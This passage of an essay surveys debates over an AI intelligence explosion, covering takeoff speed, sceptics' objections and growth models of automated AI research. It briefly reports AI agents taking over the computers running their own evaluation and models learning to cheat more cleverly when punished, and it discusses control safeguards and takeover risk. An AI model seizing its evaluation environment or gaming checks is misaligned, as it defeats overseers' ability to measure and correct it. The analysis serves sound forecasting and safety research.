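The change is harder to measure on speed. World output has not grown by anywhere near 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, but it could still be slow if factories and robots took several years to catch up with the software. In 2022 he gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance and expected to raise that to as much as 50% after an Olympiad gold, so he already considered a rapid explosion plausible. He now treats it as an urgent possibility,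 though he still calls the evidence for it weak.

Christiano warns that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The early signs that a gradual takeoff was supposed to provide have appeared. In his lectures, he argued that an attack in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, though the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Practice on weaker systems has helped only partly, since models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. According to Patel, Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence and hopes that AI systems will solve the problem during the explosion. This is the earlier bootstrapping plan, but it leaves people far less time to check the work.

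He also worries about leaks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got far enough into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, someone could steal its methods and overtake it. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take months at least, possibly six to twelve. The leaks Hanson describes may prevent a monopoly, but in this case they also take away the option of slowing down for safety.

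Others still expect a slower takeoff, though not with much confidence. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that even the lower estimate is high enough that society needs a plan.

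## The case against any explosion

Gradualists think AI will eventually transform the world, and disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how. Sceptics doubt that the feedback loop would make AI far more intelligent than people, or that such AI would change much outside the laboratory. The philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's argument into premises so that opponents could say which one they reject, and many of the sceptics' objections apply to his version.

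### From AI to AI++

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
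3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if takeoff were slow. Every step also assumes no interruption, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system. Chalmers considers such a decision the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years.

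Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that developers can usually extend the methods they use. If they reach human level through machine learning, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a brain is an exception, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

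Chalmers thought this thesis was the most promising place to attack. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on it. He defends it briefly, arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have created nothing of importance.

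### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. AI that made ten years of progress happen in one year would cause an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, but could still fall far short of the growth Thorstad doubts.

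He finds the Turing example weak because it comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Chalmers answers the second point by replacing intelligence in his argument with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, as long as it goes along with other abilities we care about. This version suits today's AI well, but it doesn't answer the first point, because better programmers may still find ever smaller improvements.

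Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, because accelerating growth rarely lasts. A 1960 model of world population implied that the population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected a plateau of around 11 billion by 2100. The tendency of accelerating growth to slow is a good reason to doubt that AI will become a thousand times more intelligent than people, but a weaker reason to doubt a tenfold acceleration that lasts a few years, which needs much less sustained growth.

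Research also tends to get harder. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He argues that giving the work to AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it.

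People who expect an explosion often accept that research productivity falls and include this in their models, but they reply that research effort would grow too. The chip industry had to hire more people and spend more money, whereas in an AI feedback loop each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Thorstad's example is compatible with this reply. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they improved about three-million-fold while the required effort rose eighteenfold. So falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion by itself, because the outcome also depends on how fast research effort grows in comparison.

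Thorstad would object that a three-million-fold increase in capacity doesn't make a computer three million times better at research. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction, and protein folding. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

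This objection partly depends on the choice of scale, since a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that his argument would fail on some scales, and limits it to measures that match our ordinary sense of intelligence. Another reply does not require measuring intelligence. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, so its research labour can grow in proportion to its computing power even if no copy gets smarter. The copies would duplicate some of one another's work, which weakens this reply but does not defeat it.

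Thorstad objects that one slow step can hold up a whole process. In his example, nine-tenths of the work becomes 100 times faster and the remaining tenth doesn't speed up, so the whole process becomes about 9.2 times faster. However much the nine-tenths speeds up, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. He concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion, but in his example progress continues at almost ten times the old speed. The limit depends heavily on how much of the work resists automation. If half of it did, progress could only double in speed.

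Thorstad's remaining objection concerns physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that there are physical limits, but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. Hardware limits also matter less for an explosion driven by software. Thorstad suggests that today's algorithms may already be near the best possible performance, but he doesn't estimate how much they could still improve.

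He argues that nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect an explosion, but he does not claim to have shown that one is impossible. If he is right, the case for fearing a takeover by a single system is also weaker, because it relies on a fast takeoff. He adds that it may be too early to prepare for distant dangers, since today's safety methods might not suit later kinds of AI. This advice is reasonable for AI that is many decades away, but relying on it would be risky if AI could be doing most AI research within a few years.

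### Speed and intelligence

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which minds run faster without becoming more intelligent. He quotes an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996 and later abandoned. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and AI systems running on the computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

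Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, explored this distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers, by comparing what people outside such a process would see with what minds inside it would experience. If every part of a society of computer minds sped up equally, its members would notice no change in themselves and would only see the outside world slow down. In Yudkowsky's example, they would experience one doubling every two years, as before, and could go on working for any number of years. Outsiders would see all of this happen within four years, too fast to follow.

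Growth can therefore look ordinary to those inside it and like a singularity to those outside. Hutter's distinction supports the sceptic because extra speed alone adds no new kind of thought, and fast minds must still wait for slow events. It is less reassuring for people outside, because governments would struggle to keep up with a century of ordinary research arriving in a year, even if people could eventually understand every result.

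### Intelligence beyond the brain

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC series of reasoning tests, argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A child who grows up without human contact does not develop normal human abilities, even with a normal brain. Most of our problem-solving ability is stored outside us, in language, books, tools and institutions. Chollet concludes that a better artificial brain would soon be limited by its surroundings, and that it takes a civilization to create a superior intelligence. He also points out that science already improves its own tools, yet by his estimate makes roughly linear progress while using exponentially more resources.

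In a 2026 article in *Science*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also treat intelligence as social and plural. They expect it to grow through many people and AI systems working together, and think it is a mistake to picture one enormous mind. This objection applies more to Yudkowsky's local explosion than to explosions in general, since a society of AI systems could also accelerate.

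Chollet's argument has a similar limitation, in that it is more convincing for medicine or manufacturing than for improving software. Language models learn from a large part of humanity's written culture, and a company can run many copies that divide up a task and share their results. AI research also takes place in an environment of code and chips, much of which the models can help improve. The models have less access to physical experiments and to practical skills that nobody has written down, which matter more in medicine and manufacturing.

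### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mostly on what happens after AI improves. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but think these will take decades and that people can shape them along the way.

Their essay separates several steps. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is a person or company's decision to use one. Diffusion is the wider spread of their use, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. Progress in invention doesn't remove the delays at the later steps.

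Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. It took about forty years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, so machines could be arranged in the order of production. Owners then had to change how they hired and trained workers. Institutions can delay a technology even longer. Air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

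Narayanan thinks software engineering shows the same pattern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, he estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for the result. If coding took no time and the rest stayed the same, the work would go only one and a half times as fast. Reliability is another obstacle. His team found that AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

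Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could far surpass people at most tasks. Some tasks, such as predicting the weather a year ahead, have built-in limits. In others, they argue, people perform well because of their training and tools, so better AI makes people better too. This argument holds only as long as the person adds something to what the AI can do. If an AI system did a task better alone, a company facing competition would have a reason to remove the person.

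### Control as safety engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor separate control from alignment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. For control, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that stop a system when something goes wrong. It also recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system access only to what its task requires.

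They expect these measures to work because they reject the premise behind Vinge's prisoner, that the system will be vastly more capable than its keepers. They also think society can refuse to hand over some kinds of power. Narayanan says a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned. But refusing requires governments to act against strong commercial interests, which he accepts will be difficult.

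The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends addressing misuse through resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society. It argues that restricting who can obtain powerful AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It also stresses that the case for resilience is separate from the case that the labour market will change slowly. A reader can therefore accept that institutions will delay AI's economic effects and still doubt that ordinary safeguards would prevent misuse.

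### What the authors have revised

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they should have said more about recursive self-improvement. They thought the field was "nowhere close" to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. They conceded that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it.

By July 2026, Narayanan was calling recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab. He now says that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the link between past and future effects. But he argues that it wouldn't automatically bring humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. The term covers everything from a program that tries out small changes to its own design to one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He expects near-term systems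 to improve most on goals that a test can check, such as speed and efficiency, and least on creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well. He and his colleagues have been testing this by giving AI agents unpublished research questions.

This is a significant concession. If AI systems made AI algorithms ten times more efficient, a company could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, which would add a great deal of research labour even if no single system became more creative. Whether the extra labour led to further large gains would depend on how much AI research needs the kind of creativity that Narayanan thinks the systems lack.

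### Research that needs no diffusion

Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe do not apply to a company using its own AI for its own research. The company can try a new model before selling it, without waiting for customers to change their habits or a hospital regulator to give approval. Electricity took decades to change factories, but an AI developer may need only weeks to change how its researchers work. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could improve AI.

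Narayanan can answer that research, like software engineering, involves much more than writing code. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. These tasks could slow the loop even inside one company. But a company can automate some of them as its models improve, without waiting for society to reorganise.

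The sceptics' claims therefore need different kinds of evidence. The table separates claims about what AI could do from claims about its effects on the world.

| Claim | Concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad: gains from self-improvement will shrink or meet bottlenecks | Capability | AI research that keeps accelerating with no extra chips or people |
| Hutter: faster thinking is not the same as greater intelligence | Capability | Nothing, since it is a distinction, but it can help us interpret a measured speed-up |
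| Chollet: intelligence depends on environment and culture | Capability | Systems that keep improving themselves with little new input from people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: people with good tools are near the limit on many tasks | Capability | AI working alone that far outperforms experts who use AI |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: institutions slow down economic change | Effects | Rapid reorganisation across many industries, including regulated ones |
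| Narayanan and Kapoor: ordinary engineering can keep AI under control | Effects | Serious failures despite well-run safeguards |

So AI research could speed up enormously while hospitals, courts and factories changed slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

Slow diffusion is also less reassuring about safety than about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation, and no customer had to adopt them first. Institutions can slow the uses people choose, but they can't delay harm in the same way if a system causes it before anyone has decided to use it.

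## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as it advances, and his opponents reply that AI would supply ever more researchers. Economists have a model that includes both effects and gives a condition for the second to outweigh the first.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Let E stand for effective research labour, in which someone who works twice as fast counts as two researchers. Chan and colleagues use the equation that Ord took from Jones, without its constant:

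dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model, because research produces the growth but the research workforce expands for reasons outside the model. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. If β is 1, the percentage growth rate achieved by the same team halves each time A doubles.

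Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles because the systems need half as much computing power to run, the company can run twice as many of them, so E doubles too. If A doubles because training becomes more efficient, the company gets a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that this adds just as much research labour, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

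dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each improvement then adds more research labour than is needed to offset the growing difficulty. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

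Good's argument omits this condition, so his "unquestionably" was too strong. If λ is less than β, a machine that met his definition could make each successor better than the last while progress slowed from year to year.

### Estimates of r

When the research workforce grows at a steady rate, A grows r times as fast, so one can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort and took the rates of software progress from earlier studies. They used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fit the data, continuing a line of research that Epoch AI's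 *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced.

The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models (1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include values below 1. At face value, these figures make acceleration after full automation more likely than not.

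Historical progress in software came while computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, for example, greatly outperforms older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but only slightly when trained with little. An estimate that credits all of the historical progress to researchers will therefore be too high for a period in which the stock of chips is constant.

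Other biases make r look too low. Most estimates leave out post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant) and the software that lets models use tools. They also treat a more capable system as a larger number of ordinary ones, although one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Using paper counts to measure research effort could make the estimate too high or too low. Language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision, so a count limited to language research misses some of the effort behind them. This affects the estimate if the missing effort grew at a different rate from the effort counted. Ho and Whitfill also had limited data on output, with only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

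They also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Each year from late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. Weighting computing at two-thirds of the research budget and labour at one-third gives an r of about 0.96. The true value may be higher, because this method ignores academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which probably grew more slowly. But an estimate this close to 1 doesn't support either acceleration or a fizzle.

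### Nine doublings

Chan and colleagues use the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress might become. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings take

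4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 24% shorter than the last | about 17 months | 11 times the starting rate |
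| 1 | 1 | 1 | always 4.5 months | 40.5 months | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | about 75 months | 29% of the starting rate |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as efficient in every row, so even the last case, which takes more than six years, involves a lot of progress.

The 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r, because the growth rate changes with the difference. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 17 doublings and 32 months. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the data determine the ratio better than the separate exponents.

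The starting pace is uncertain too. A doubling every 4.5 months means more than a sixfold improvement each year, and published estimates range from about threefold to tenfold. At threefold a year, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and all nine would take about 29 months.

On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any sudden gain when automation is complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a person's working day of research. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while these estimates imply the equivalent of 20 million, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the estimate of tokens per working day is wrong by a factor of ten.

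The value of r determines whether acceleration can sustain itself, but a sudden gain of this kind could cause an intelligence explosion even if r were below 1. If automation multiplied effective research labour by ten at once, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1, progress would immediately become 6.3 times as fast. It would then slow as ideas got harder to find, but the nine doublings would take only about a year, compared with 40.5 months at the old pace.

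The model can't be right for long in the most favourable row, where r = 1.39, because A would become infinite within two months of the ninth doubling. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the equation for economies growing by a few percent a year. The equation also puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

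### Computing power for experiments

The calculation also assumes that more AI researchers are useful even without more chips to test their ideas on. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by replacing E with a combination of labour and computing power for experiments. The result depends on how easily each can replace the other, measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus used. The table gives their conditions in terms of r and β.

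| Labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | r times labour's share of research above 1 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the intermediate case, if labour accounts for a third of research, r would have to exceed 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is close to that. If the two inputs are complements, a large enough AI workforce eventually runs short of experiments, and extra researchers add almost nothing. Growth would then continue to accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean that a constant team of human researchers could set off an explosion.

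They estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. The companies responded by buying so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. This gives σ = 2.58, a high degree of substitution.

But a company that trains larger models may also need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models each company could afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet labour's share of spending still fell, which suggests that the companies couldn't replace experiments with researchers. The new estimate is σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically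 indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has a different weakness. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

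Whether automated research would keep accelerating depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Henry Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that algorithms have recently improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. They suggest the gap may exist because companies expected to have more chips every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them.

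Even if labour and computing power are complements, progress could speed up a great deal before it reached a limit. In his post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson imagines an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers working with today's chips. He sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, at about 0.83, which makes them mild complements. Software progress then reaches a maximum of about 30 times its original speed. At σ = 0 it would not speed up. The ratio of computing power to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which is a reason to doubt the lowest values of σ. This evidence is weaker if progress depends on large experiments, because their number has grown much less.

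### Data, human tasks and training runs

A shortage of data is a separate problem. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly replaced this text with synthetic data. A model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that pass a check. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking is quick. It should also work for much of AI research, since researchers can test whether a change makes a program train faster. In biology, however, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes months.

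How much this matters depends on where past software progress came from. If most of it came from better data, as some researchers argue, AI systems would have to produce better data as well as better algorithms. They can already filter text and write practice problems, but Cunningham and colleagues think filtering training text gives only a one-time gain.

Some research tasks may also continue to need people for a long time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research labour from each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Tasks in the model are complements, so extra labour on the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of people on the others. Efficiency alone therefore leads to a limit, and acceleration can continue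 only if the human share keeps shrinking. Thorstad's example leaves out this possibility by assuming that a tenth of the work never speeds up. That tenth sets a permanent limit only if AI never learns to do it. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow the rest.

Training time is another constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, but in the 17-month calculation the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days. Developers couldn't fit a full training run into each of the later doublings, so most of the gains would have to come from other methods, such as better post-training of an existing model or faster code for running it. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, unless developers used the savings to train larger models. Nobody knows how far these methods can reduce the generation time, which is the length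 of one round of the loop.

### How strong the loop is now

All of this concerns a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Progress accelerates without additional chips or people if the product of three numbers is above 1:

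1. The return to research, meaning the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.
3. The number of ECI points gained per unit of growth in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third number, about 6.5, comes from the relation between computing power and ECI scores across many models, assuming that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more computing power. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second number must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive.

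To see why, suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, which raises the score by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%, just enough to produce the next 1% improvement as quickly as the last. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

A rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

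The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also covers only people's work, while research effort includes computing power. Both suggest the true average gain is below 9% per point. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last ten points, it would have been about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and Chan and colleagues say that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed.

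The threshold is uncertain. One recent estimate puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, rather than the threefold the calibration assumes. With everything else unchanged, the return to research would double and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough for acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The calibration is useful for identifying what to measure, but it is weak evidence that acceleration has not begun.

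It also shows how far the present is from the case that Chan and colleagues model, in which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 1% to research labour. At 9% per point, a 1% gain has been adding about 0.6% to research effort.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

A single-number index can hide differences between abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could improve at an accelerating rate on tasks like making training programs faster while gaining little skill in running a business or treating patients.

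They expect a narrow acceleration to come first, probably in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics. This resembles Narayanan's view that near-term systems will improve most on goals a test can check. A broad acceleration would also require better algorithms to keep improving broad abilities by as much as before, which might not happen if those abilities depend on scarce data from the outside world. But a narrow system might discover a general method, such as one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, and the acceleration would then spread.

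Even the narrow loop may accelerate only in short bursts. If AI can make only some parts of training cheaper, the other parts soon account for most of the cost, like the slow step in Thorstad's example. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

A test by METR suggests that such limits matter at present. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept making progress at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' results came from a single run on a single task, and a program that many people have already optimised may have few easy gains left. Still, the test is direct evidence against the idea that a company can buy steady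 progress just by running more copies of today's systems.

### Estimates of the size

Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden at Forethought estimated in 2025 how large a software-driven explosion would be. Their model combines the speed-up when AI first takes over all AI research, the value of r at that point, and the distance to the limits of software. In the model, r falls as software approaches those limits. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

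These numbers depend heavily on judgment, because nobody has measured the initial speed-up or the distance to the limits. They also apply only if full automation happens. They imply that a moderate explosion is likely and a very large one is not. Governments would struggle to deal with three years of progress in one year, but that is much slower than the passage to superintelligence that Yudkowsky described.

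The evidence behind most of these models also comes from a small group of people. Whitfill is an author of three of the studies discussed here, and Davidson worked on the Forethought estimates and is one of Chan's co-authors. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent teams had produced them.

### Chips and revenue

A software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a larger one. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such connected loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI companies. In their version, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the loops sum to more than 1. By their rough calibration, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6. The loops through chips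 and data would have to add more than about 0.4, and nobody has measured their strength.

Davidson and his co-authors also find that if AI automates research on both software and hardware fast enough, growth can become explosive, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, even though some tasks still resist automation. This is a property of the equations, not a forecast, but it shows that bottlenecks in software research would not by themselves rule out continued acceleration, because progress in hardware could relieve the shortage of computing power.

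These loops are slower because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been doubling about every seven months, but investors have paid for much of that growth in expectation of future revenue. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster too.

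*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a wider loop, an "industrial explosion" in which AI speeds up technology in general, causing industry to expand rapidly. It gives labour a weight of 70% in research as a whole, based on US research spending. That is about twice labour's share at OpenAI, as estimated by Ho and Whitfill. If these shares are a good guide, cheap AI labour would do more for research in general than for AI research, although many other fields rely on slow physical experiments. The paper allows for fixed delays of a few years between extra research and its results, which would postpone the effect but not cancel it.

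### What to measure

Most of the missing facts are in the companies' own records. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on spending on those AI systems. With such figures, outsiders could estimate r without counting papers and track whether the gain per ECI point is nearing the threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making this kind of reporting compulsory.

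Research labour and the number of chips have always grown together, so records of past progress can't show what would happen if only labour grew. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A company could give teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Researchers could also change the algorithms while holding the training data constant, to measure how much progress depends on data. Another experiment could test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones.

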